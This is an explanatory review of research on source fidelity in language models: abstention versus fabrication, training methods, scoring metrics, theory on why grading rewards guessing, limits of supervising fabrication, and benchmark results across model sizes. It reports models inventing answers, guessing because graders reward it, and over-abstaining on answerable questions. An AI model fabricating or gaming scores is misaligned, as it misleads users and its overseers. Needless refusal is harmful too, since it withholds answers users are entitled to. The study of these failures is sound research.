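# Targeted fine-tuning and model size as ways to make language models faithful to their sources and unwilling to fabricate

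## What the claim says and how it can be tested

In research on large language models, source fidelity means stating only what a supplied document supports, without distorting it. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. People increasingly use them to answer questions from material they supply, such as a contract, a set of medical notes, or pages that a search engine has just returned (known as retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). The models often go beyond that material. When it lacks the information, according to Abbes, Prato and colleagues in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, models speculate or rely on what they remember from training. A developer can respond by building a more capable model or by training an existing one further, specifically to stay faithful to its sources. Some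 researchers hold that the further training is enough and costs far less than a bigger model.

A reading test from 2018 contains a good specimen of the problem. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to write questions that a given Wikipedia paragraph could not answer. One paragraph, from the article on the Endangered Species Act, lists earlier measures: a 1929 law on migratory birds, a treaty of 1937 that banned hunting two kinds of whale (right and gray), and, from 1940, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph never names it. Consider three responses:

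- "The Bald Eagle Protection Act." The words are in the paragraph, which supports them as the name of a different measure.
- "The Gray Whale Convention." This name is made up for the example, and nothing in the paragraph suggests it.
- "The paragraph does not name the treaty."

Only the last keeps to the evidence. The Bald Eagle answer is the more tempting mistake because it is the right type of thing and appears in the text near the date mentioned in the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that about half of the wrong answers to such questions, from both machines and people, exactly matched the tempting phrase in the text.

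### Terms

The third response is an abstention, meaning the model declines to answer because the evidence or its knowledge is insufficient. Refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour with a different cause. The other two responses are fabrications. A fabrication is an answer, detail or citation given as fact that neither the supplied material nor the model's knowledge supports. It is still a fabrication if it borrows a phrase from the page.

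The treaty question is a grounded task, meaning that the model answers from supplied documents. In a closed-book task, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what training has stored in its weights (the numbers inside the network). Restraint matters in both, but it is easier to check in a grounded task because anyone can reread the passage. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* that many closed-book tests count a question as "known" because its answer is in Wikipedia, even though a model trained on Wikipedia may not have retained that fact.

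The evidence boundary separates what the supplied material supports from what it does not. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define it formally in *Sufficient Context*. A context is sufficient for a question if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the context. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Paris could be the one in Texas. If the context also includes that Ali took a weekend train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

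People and machines both sometimes misjudge whether a source answers a question. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their supposedly unanswerable questions, 7 turned out to be answerable. The best automatic labeller that Joren and colleagues tried agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately hard cases. Small differences between high-scoring models may therefore come from labelling errors.

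Other papers use different terms for much the same property. *Luna* (2024), which presents a detector of unsupported text, treats support, answer faithfulness, groundedness and attribution as synonyms. The grading instructions in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) count an answer as unfaithful if it contradicts the context or adds information not found in it. An abstention does neither, so a model could pass this test by abstaining on every question.

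### Fidelity to a source and truth

A faithful answer can be false. *OCC-RAG* (Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on small models for document question answering, gives the example of a passage in which Charles de Gaulle is elected first president of the United States in 2022. If a model is asked who the first US president was and answers "Charles de Gaulle", it is faithful to the passage. "George Washington" is true but unfaithful, and "Donald Trump", which one small model answered, is neither true nor faithful. Benchmarks of fidelity mark the de Gaulle answer as correct. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a suite of safety tests, separates the benchmark FaithEval from factuality tests because FaithEval gives credit for following the context even when the context is flawed or contradicts common sense. High fidelity therefore does not protect against a bad source, but it does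 let a reader trace an error back to the document.

Researchers disagree over how to treat a correct answer that comes from a model's memory. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, ask what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. One version of their passage mentions "compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and a second version omits only the words "in Massachusetts in 1852". If a model reads the shortened version and still answers "1852", it is right, but Zhang and colleagues count the answer as an error, which they call internal knowledge leakage. Joren and colleagues are less strict. They want a correct answer whenever the context and the model's parametric knowledge are together enough, and an abstention otherwise. The choice matters a lot because, in Joren and colleagues' tests, leading models answered correctly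 35–62% of the time with insufficient context. The strict rule makes sense for a lawyer who needs to know what a particular contract provides, but in general search it would reject many correct answers. A fair test has to tell the model which rule applies, and Zhang and colleagues do instruct every model to answer only from the context.

### Methods of training

Every method here starts from a model already pretrained on a very large body of text. Targeted fine-tuning trains such a model further on data or rewards chosen to change one behaviour. The term also covers specialised mid-training, which is a longer run on a large purpose-built corpus. Scaling, the alternative, uses more parameters, more pretraining data and more computing power to raise capability in general.

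Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. At each token, training adjusts the weights to make the correct next token more probable; formally, it minimises the sum of −log p(token | everything before it). Savkin and colleagues compute this sum over the response alone, so the model learns to produce answers rather than the passages. To teach abstention by SFT, developers include examples like the treaty question, with "The paragraph does not name the treaty" as the response to copy.

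Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The most common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses, each response receives a reward, and training makes the high-reward responses more likely. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, scores each response relative to others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight responses to the treaty question, of which two abstain (reward +1) and six give a name (reward −1). The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each abstention scores +1.73 and each invented name −0.58. Training then shifts the model towards abstaining. If all eight responses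 had named a treaty, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. This kind of RL can only strengthen a behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally, which is one reason to run SFT first.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the number of parameters that any of these methods has to train. They freeze the original weights and learn a correction to selected weight matrices, written as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. For a correction of rank 16, the two thin matrices have 131,072 entries in total, or 0.8% as many.

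### Four questions

The claim that training can stand in for size runs together several claims, and each needs its own comparison.

1. Can training instil the behaviour at all? This calls for one base model, tested before and after, with a control copy that went through similar training without the relevant lesson.
2. Does a small trained model match a larger general one on restraint? Here the test items are questions whose passages lack the answer, and the comparison is between models of different sizes.
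3. Does the small model match the larger one on the whole grounded task, correct answers included?
4. Is it cheaper? The bill has to include making the training data and running the finished model, at equal performance.

Published claims correspond to different items on this list. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, concludes that a model can learn to judge whether the available information supports a causal claim, but does not address model size. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 35 finished models and infers that resistance to fabrication "appears to be a separately trained capability", because models equally good at finding facts differ widely in how often they invent them. That is a reasonable guess, but the comparison did not control how the models had been trained.

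The bolder claims concern the whole task. *Humains-Junior* (2025), a developer's paper on its own 3.8-billion-parameter model, attributes the model's competitive factual accuracy to "behavioral fine-tuning rather than scale". It also acknowledges that scores on the leaderboard it uses have tracked model size closely. Savkin and colleagues claim that their 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models match or exceed general-purpose models two to six times larger on reasoning, faithfulness and refusal. That is a real difference in size, but much smaller than the difference between a small model and the largest ones.

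Scoring can confuse a model's restraint with its competence. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), which tests fine-tuned models on conflicting evidence, reports a "factual grounding" score averaged over 608 answerable examples plus any unanswerable ones the model answered. A base model that rarely abstains is therefore scored on up to 128 extra examples that have no grounded answer, and its grounding score falls because it failed to abstain. When only answerable examples are compared, the possible score ranges for base and fine-tuned models overlap in 6 of 12 cases. The paper interprets its results as showing that base models, given a well-specified prompt, already write competitive grounded answers but can't reliably decide whether to answer.

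### Measures

Zhang and colleagues avoid this mixing in their benchmark, PFaithBench, by asking each question twice, once with sufficient context, which gives the response y⁺, and once with insufficient context, which gives y⁻. In their notation, each response is correct (C), wrong (W) or an abstention (IDK, for "I don't know"), and P is the share of questions.

| Measure | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
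| Over-answering | P(y⁻ is C or W) | answers although the context is insufficient |
| Over-abstention | P(y⁺ is IDK) | abstains although the context is sufficient |
| Answer accuracy | P(y⁺ is C) | answers correctly with sufficient context |
| Abstention accuracy | P(y⁻ is IDK) | abstains with insufficient context |
| Strict paired accuracy | P(y⁺ is C and y⁻ is IDK) | does both on the same question |

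Abstention accuracy is simply 100% minus over-answering. Answer accuracy is not 100% minus over-abstention, because a model can also answer and be wrong.

This example compares four models on 100 questions, each asked with both contexts, for a total of 200 prompts. The numbers below are invented. One model always answers, one always abstains, one abstains at random half the time, and one distinguishes imperfectly between the two contexts.

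| | Always answers | Always abstains | Abstains at random | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context: correct / wrong / abstains | 84 / 16 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 42 / 8 / 50 | 78 / 12 / 10 |
| Insufficient context: answers / abstains | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 15 / 85 |
| Refusal rate over all 200 prompts | 0% | 100% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Over-answering | 100% | 0% | 50% | 15% |
| Over-abstention | 0% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
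| Answer accuracy | 84% | 0% | 42% | 78% |
| Abstention accuracy | 0% | 100% | 50% | 85% |
| Strict paired accuracy | 0% | 0% | 21% | 68% |

The random model and the discriminating one have almost the same refusal rate, even though the random model's refusals don't depend on whether the evidence is sufficient. Counting refusals only on insufficient contexts is worse, because the model that always abstains then scores 100%. Li and colleagues therefore define two refusal rates in their survey, one over unknown questions, which should be high, and one over known questions, which should be low. Indiscriminate refusal also occurs in real training runs. Yin trained a control model on scrambled pairings of the training material, and its false refusal rate was 91.1%.

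A single overall accuracy figure does not help much either. Over the 200 prompts, the model that always abstains behaves correctly 50% of the time, and the one that always answers does so only 42% of the time. The 2018 reading test had the same problem. Of its 8,862 test questions, 4,332 had no answer, so a system that abstained on all of them would score 48.9, while the best real system at the time reached 66.3.

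Strict paired accuracy also provides information that separate tests of answering and abstaining do not. The discriminating model's separate scores of 78% and 85% show only that its paired score is between 63% and 78%. Determining that it is 68% requires checking which questions the model got right both times.

Some studies instead report Youden's J, which in this setting is abstention accuracy minus over-abstention. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) uses it to score models on answerable and unknowable items together. J is zero for the first three models in the example and 75 points for the discriminating one, so it detects indiscriminate refusal well. However, it ignores whether the answers are correct, so competence has to be judged by answer accuracy. A model could reach a J of 100 by abstaining on every unknowable item and answering every answerable one incorrectly.

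All of these measures treat a response as one unit. This suits questions with short answers, but a summary of several paragraphs can have nine faithful sentences and a fabricated figure in the tenth. For longer text, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a procedure in which human annotators judge whether identified sources support a model's text. *Luna*'s detector checks individual tokens and marks the parts of a response that the context does not support.

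## Theoretical arguments about training incentives and model size

Some theoretical arguments suggest that restraint depends mainly on what training rewards, and others that it depends on how well a model reads. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the most detailed account of why models invent things. It argues that pretraining leads to false statements even when the training text is free of errors, and that the usual way of grading models then perpetuates them. The paper defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which in a closed-book task is close to a fabrication. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

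### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that can't reliably recognise valid statements should also make mistakes when it writes them. To make this exact, they divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid statements V and errors E, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. A base model (one that has had only pretraining) gives each statement x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.

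They then define a quiz called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from E. The model's own probabilities supply the answers: a statement counts as "valid" if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err_IIV is the share of quiz items that this rule gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

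Here δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the probability the training distribution gives them.

To prove this, let A be the set of statements above the threshold. The rule misclassifies errors inside A and valid statements outside it, so 2 × err_IIV equals the share of E inside A plus the share of training text outside A.

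- Every error in A has a probability above 1/|E|. The share of E inside A is therefore no more than the model's probability of producing an error from A.
- The share of training text outside A is no more than δ plus the model's probability of producing something outside A. That something is either an error or one of at most |V| valid statements, each with a probability of 1/|E| or less.

Adding the two gives err + |V|/|E| + δ on the right-hand side, which is the bound rearranged.

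If a stranger's birthday never appears in the training text, and the text always answers birthday questions with a date, a model that has learned this pattern can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date's probability falls just below it. The rule therefore rejects the true date along with the wrong ones, and err_IIV is 1/2. The true date and "I don't know" are both valid responses, so the lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

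A model that always responds "I don't know" makes no errors on this question. It escapes the bound because it puts all its probability on a response that the training text never gives, which makes its δ 1. Pretraining discourages this, because whenever δ is not zero, rescaling the probabilities of the statements above the threshold would reduce the training loss. A well-optimised base model should therefore have a small δ. Later training has no such constraint, and Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their theorem is therefore compatible with teaching a model restraint, and it gives a reason why that restraint has to come from something other than the pretraining objective.

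They also derive a bound for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. A base model's error rate on these facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in training. Alan Turing devised this share as an estimate of how much a sample leaves unseen. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula subtracts further terms, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a million examples that term is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed error rate to about 8%. With 100 million examples the guaranteed rate is about 18%. The bound holds for any algorithm that learns from the same examples, so extra parameters do not help with these facts, although more data might.

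### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to the way benchmarks score models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Abstaining therefore always scores zero, while a guess with any chance of being right, such as a 1 in 365 guess at a birthday, scores more than zero on average.

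They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1−t), where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If the model's probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying through by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term −pt appears on both sides and cancels, leaving p > t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the expected score is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip; the *Nature* version has 3.)

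Results from two OpenAI models show how much the scoring can matter. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary for general readers, gives the models' results on SimpleQA, a closed-book test of short factual questions. The last three columns of the table score those results under different penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| | Abstains | Correct | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
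|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| Always abstains | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Neither model was told of a penalty before the test, so the negative scores are a little unfair to both. But when Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule to four leading models of late 2025, all four still scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

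The same experiment shows how accuracy scores can discourage a remedy. The researchers had each model write two independent responses and abstain if they were inconsistent. This consistency check reduced wrong answers in all four models but also reduced correct ones, so a developer choosing between versions by accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved the scores.

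The argument includes no measurement of how far leaderboards have shaped the models that people use. Vempala, a co-author, described the 2025 work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk of the same name. The proof establishes that a model trained to maximise such a score should guess, but whether developers optimise for those scores strongly enough to explain today's fabrications is an empirical question.

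### When the evidence is in the prompt

The bound on arbitrary facts does not carry over directly to grounded tasks. It assumes that each question's correct answer is random and independent of the others, so nothing else the model has seen helps to predict it. In a grounded task, the prompt contains the evidence. The passage on the Endangered Species Act determines which responses to the treaty question are acceptable, and a model that has never heard of the treaty can still work out that the passage does not name it. Comparing an answer with a passage is also much the same task for every passage, which makes it more like spelling than recalling birthdays. The general bound still holds when the prompt includes a passage, but it allows an error rate near zero if the model separates supported from unsupported answers well, because its err_IIV is then low.

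The notion of an error also differs. The proof grew out of a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala, which had no prompts. *Innovation* (2026), a mathematical paper on that framework, explains that a fact in the framework is any statement that belongs to the distribution of training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. By this standard, when the passage names Charles de Gaulle as the first US president, the answer "Charles de Gaulle" is a hallucination and "George Washington" is not, whereas source fidelity requires the answer "Charles de Gaulle".

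The bound becomes relevant again when a model adds information that is not in the source. If it tries to supply the treaty's name from memory, the task is closed-book again, and the model is likely to get the name wrong if it appeared only once or never in training.

Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about grading also applies to models with search, because a right-or-wrong grader still rewards a guess when the search fails to settle the answer. This depends on the grader giving every abstention zero. Many grounded tests, including the 2018 reading test, count an abstention as correct when the passage lacks the answer. Suppose a model gives probability s to the passage being sufficient, and would answer correctly with probability a if it were. Answering scores s × a on average and abstaining scores 1 − s. With a at 84%, answering scores higher only when s is above 1/1.84,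 or about 54%. So a test that has enough unanswerable questions and gives credit for abstaining on them already removes much of the reward for fabricating.

### Imitating answers that the model does not know

Supervised fine-tuning, also known as behaviour cloning, trains a model on example answers, and this can itself teach the model to fabricate. John Schulman, the lead developer of ChatGPT, made this argument in an April 2023 lecture at UC Berkeley, which Berkeley News released as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. The Decoder, a technology news site, illustrates it with a training question that asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to report what it knows. If it did not, the example teaches it to produce a film title without knowing the answer. "Solo"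 is correct in both cases, so checking the training data for errors would not find the problem.

A human labeller may also write "I don't know" for a question that the model could have answered, which teaches the model to withhold answers it knows. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a forum post, argues more generally that a model will become systematically overconfident if the demonstrator knows more than it does, and underconfident if the demonstrator knows less. This is hard to avoid because the people who write the examples usually can't see what the model knows. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports related experiments, which found that models' invented answers tend to mirror the responses in fine-tuning examples about facts the model didn't know.

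Grounded tasks mostly avoid this problem because the labeller and the model have the same passage, and a labeller who writes only what the passage supports uses no private knowledge. The problem returns if the labeller adds something from memory to be helpful, such as the treaty's name, because the model then sees an answer with no visible source. Training sets carry the same risk if they were written without consulting the documents or copied from a stronger model that answers partly from memory.

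A weaker form of the problem probably remains even with careful labels. The passage about Ali's weekend train from Paris is sufficient only if the reader infers which Paris is meant. Without that inference, the passage does not support the answer, so training a small model that can't make it on enough such examples might teach the model to guess. If so, the right training data would depend on model size, and examples that suit a large model could make a small one less faithful.

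### The case for scale

The Ali example also supports the main argument for bigger models. To decide whether evidence is sufficient, a model has to understand the question, find the relevant sentences, combine them and notice what is missing. This kind of comprehension generally improves with capability. A model that reads badly can err in either direction, by mistaking the Bald Eagle Protection Act for the treaty or by overlooking an answer that is there.

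Kalai and colleagues provide some formal support. In their framework, errors come from missing information and also from what they call poor models. The error rate of a given type of model is at least about twice the lowest quiz error that any model of that type can reach, whatever its training. Their example is a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from only the two words before it. Whether the sentence to be finished is "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", the model's input is just "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common and these are the only endings, the model is wrong at least half the time, however its training rewards accuracy.

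Modern models also make mistakes about text in their prompts. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to the model rather than to missing data. This supports the view that capability matters, but it is weaker evidence that size does, since the model that failed was already very large and the improvement came from reasoning at length.

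Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, provides another argument for scale. A Stanford lecture on factuality cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that larger models are better calibrated. But OpenAI rejects the idea that only larger models are intelligent enough to avoid hallucinations. It gives the example of a question in Māori, where a small model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident it is. According to OpenAI, calibration takes much less computation than accuracy.

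This argument is correct, but it is harder to apply to grounded tasks. A small model given an English contract is like the model with some knowledge of Māori, because it can read the document but not always well. Calibration also takes little computation, partly because a model can be calibrated without being informative. For example, a model might be given 200 prompts, half with sufficient context, and be unable to tell the two halves apart, even though it would answer correctly whenever the context was sufficient. If it reports 50% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, it should abstain on all 200 prompts, so its strict paired accuracy would be zero.

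A change in incentives can make almost any model more cautious, whatever its size. But a model needs reading ability to be cautious only when the evidence is insufficient, and this is the strongest argument for scale. The theory doesn't specify how large a model has to be. Noticing that one paragraph does not name a treaty may take very little reading ability, and a small model that already reads well enough would gain more from better incentives than from extra parameters. Extra parameters could matter more for inferences across many documents.

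### What a supervisor can see

Mason and Anand (2026) claim in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that a supervisor who sees only a model's text can't reliably distinguish honest output from plausible fabrication. In their formal model, this holds regardless of the language model's size or training procedure. If their result applied to grounded tasks, nobody could train a model to be faithful to its sources by grading its responses.

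They prove two theorems, one of which concerns a model whose response depends only on the question. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and abstain if it does not. The question is identical in both cases, so the model's response probabilities are too. Honesty with a margin of 10% would require a 90% chance of the correct answer and a 90% chance of abstaining, which add up to 180%. The same contradiction arises for any margin below 50%.

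The other theorem allows the model to read retrieved documents, so it could in principle behave differently in the two worlds. Now the supervisor is the one who is limited, because they can do only a certain amount of checking. If verifying a response would take more checking than that in both worlds, the supervisor sees the same text and gives the same reward in each. Mason and Anand conclude that training can't teach the model to answer in one world and abstain in the other.

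Their assumptions are therefore that the supervisor sees only the response text, that checking it takes too much effort, and that learning depends only on what the supervisor observes. The second assumption fails when a task is grounded in a short source. A supervisor can check a name proposed for the 1937 treaty by rereading one paragraph, then reward the name if it appears there and penalise it otherwise, so the two cases produce different training signals. The contradiction about Dr Yamamoto also disappears, because the model's input now includes the paragraph and differs between the cases.

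Mason and Anand acknowledge much of this. They limit the result to supervision during use, and note that people who prepare training data can spend far longer on each example. They also say the impossibility result does not cover systems that show their retrieved documents, and they recommend tying every claim to a source that someone can look up. These limits make the result much narrower than the abstract suggests.

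The proof about learning has a weakness even where checking takes too much effort: it assumes that each training update depends only on the supervisor's observation. When a model reads documents, the update also depends on those documents, which differ between the two worlds. A model could also learn from cases that are easy to check and apply the lesson to cases that are hard to check. The computer-checked part of the proof covers only the step from identical observations to identical updates. The paper describes the conclusion that no algorithm can then learn the distinction as following informally.

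The experiment used 200 closed-book questions, half of them unanswerable, and four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models' stated confidence ranked correct answers above fabrications only 28–36% of the time, worse than the 50% expected by chance. Without any checking, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. When a supervisor could check 30% of them, choosing the longest responses raised the figure to 87.6%, and choosing by the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities raised it to 90.2%. Adding a lookup of whether cited works exist raised it to 91.8%. When the supervisor could check only 10%, the lookup did not help (81.1% with it, 81.7% without). The sample was small and no question came with a source document, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a supervisor would do with one.

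Long documents bring back some of the original problem. If a model answers a question about a 300-page contract and quotes the clause it relied on, a supervisor can check the clause in a minute. If it abstains, the supervisor may have to read all 300 pages to find out whether it should have answered. Over-abstention is therefore harder to detect than fabrication when supervision is limited. Developers can avoid this reading during training by building paired examples themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did for their benchmark, because they then already know which version of a document contains enough information to answer the question.

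## Measurements across model sizes and generations

In tests of finished models of many sizes, larger models usually answer more accurately when a document contains the answer, but they are not reliably better at abstaining when it doesn't. Performance at abstaining can differ more between two developers' models of the same size than between one developer's small and large models.

### Early results on size

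Some early measurements suggested that increasing model size made models less truthful. *TruthfulQA* (2021) is a closed-book test of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies this result as unwanted imitation, in which a model repeats misinformation from its training text.

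The larger models also gave more informative answers, so the smaller models may have been more truthful partly because they said very little. This can't be the whole explanation, because the larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between ready-made answers. In that format, GPT-Neo/J was 12% less truthful with 6 billion parameters than with 125 million.

A similar worry was that larger models would be less faithful to the documents they are given, because they have more memorised answers to fall back on. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training, and found that the models relied too much on memorised answers. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found such answers relatively rare in the systems it studied, but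 warned that this would not hold for models with substantially more knowledge stored in their parameters.

Since then, developers have come to rely on post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant that follows instructions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured how post-training affects abstention in Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. The post-trained copies were more accurate and more likely to abstain than the base model, though not on questions that lacked necessary context. The last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, made them less likely to abstain. Since post-training can make a model more or less likely to abstain, a model's size no longer indicates how much it will imitate its training text.

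### How PFaithBench pairs its contexts

The most detailed measurements across sizes come from PFaithBench, a benchmark Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026. They started from four existing datasets. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA contain multi-hop questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia passages. SQuAD has single-hop questions, each answered by one paragraph. ConFiQA pairs each question with a passage that agrees with real-world facts and a counterfactual passage that contradicts them.

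The researchers made each insufficient context by changing the sufficient one as little as possible. For multi-hop questions, they replaced one of the necessary passages with an irrelevant one. For the other questions, they had a language model remove or obscure the evidence for the answer, and two postgraduate students checked that the evidence was gone. The students rejected between a fifth and a quarter of these rewrites. The benchmark has 3,344 questions: 1,000 multi-hop, 762 single-hop, 791 with ConFiQA's original passages and 791 with its counterfactual ones.

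The researchers restricted every model to the context and instructed it to respond "I don't know" if the context was insufficient. Another language model then labelled each response by comparing it with a reference answer. For a counterfactual passage, the reference answer was the one the passage supported.

The multi-hop questions are probably a less reliable test than the rest, because some ask for a comparison between two things, whose answer a model can often guess. When Zhang and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B only to answer, it got 52.8% of the multi-hop questions right when the context was insufficient, but only 12.7% of the single-hop ones.

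### Over-answering by size

The benchmark's 39 entries come from seven model families and range from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They cover 27 models, because Zhang and colleagues tested 12 of them twice, with and without a thinking mode in which the model writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Zhang and colleagues state that 35 of the 39 entries lean towards over-answering, although their table of averages shows 34. The five exceptions in the table are Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B without thinking, Phi-3-mini and both Olmo models.

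The next table shows five model families, with thinking mode turned off where available. All figures are averages over the four question sets. The last column is Youden's J (abstention accuracy minus over-abstention), calculated from those averages.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Answer accuracy | Strict paired accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 8.7% | 65.3% | 33.4% | 42.6 |
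| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.2% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 50.1% | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.3% | 10.6% | 55.0% | 27.3% | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.2% | 10.8% | 53.5% | 26.3% | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.3% | 18.6% | 63.1% | 44.6% | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.4% | 26.6% | 64.2% | 50.6% | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 12.4% | 75.0% | 55.5% | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.8% | 8.1% | 78.2% | 51.7% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 35.3% | 12.4% | 56.9% | 34.7% | 52.3 |
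| Qwen3.5-2B | 43.3% | 5.8% | 68.6% | 38.3% | 50.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 35.3% | 6.0% | 76.5% | 48.1% | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1% | 5.6% | 79.5% | 52.5% | 62.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30.4% | 5.6% | 78.8% | 53.8% | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.3% | 15.6% | 45.2% | 28.5% | 47.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.4% | 3.9% | 75.3% | 36.4% | 44.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 34.1% | 5.7% | 74.3% | 49.2% | 60.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 37.9% | 32.4% | 39.4 |
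| Olmo-3.1-32B | 16.9% | 18.1% | 67.5% | 55.7% | 65.0 |

The results for the two Llama models fit the case for scale well. The larger model over-answers much less and wrongly abstains only slightly more often, so it is better at detecting whether the evidence is there.

In Qwen3, over-answering falls from 48.3% at 0.6B to 18.4% at 8B, then rises to 33.8% at 32B. But the 8B model abstains on more than a quarter of the questions it should answer. Its J is almost the same as the 4B model's, so its lower over-answering comes mostly from abstaining more often in general. The 14B model distinguishes sufficient from insufficient contexts better than the 8B model, even though it over-answers more. From 14B to 32B, answer accuracy improves by three points, but strict paired accuracy drops by almost four because the larger model abstains less.

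The 32B Olmo model's strict paired accuracy is 23 points higher than the 7B model's, although its over-answering rate is also higher, at 16.9% compared with 12.2%. The 7B model over-answers less because it abstains so often, even on nearly half of the answerable questions, while the 32B model abstains much more selectively. A study that reported only over-answering would therefore make the larger model look worse.

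Across these families, larger models tend to distinguish better between sufficient and insufficient contexts, but the overall tendency to answer follows no consistent pattern. The five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in the table have J values between 39 and 62. Models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, including two that the table leaves out (Qwen3.6-27B without thinking and Gemma-4-31B), range from 58 to 70. The improvement seems to level off, since Llama-3.1-70B scores 61, no better than Qwen3-14B. However, these comparisons between families are rough, and some of the larger models are also newer.

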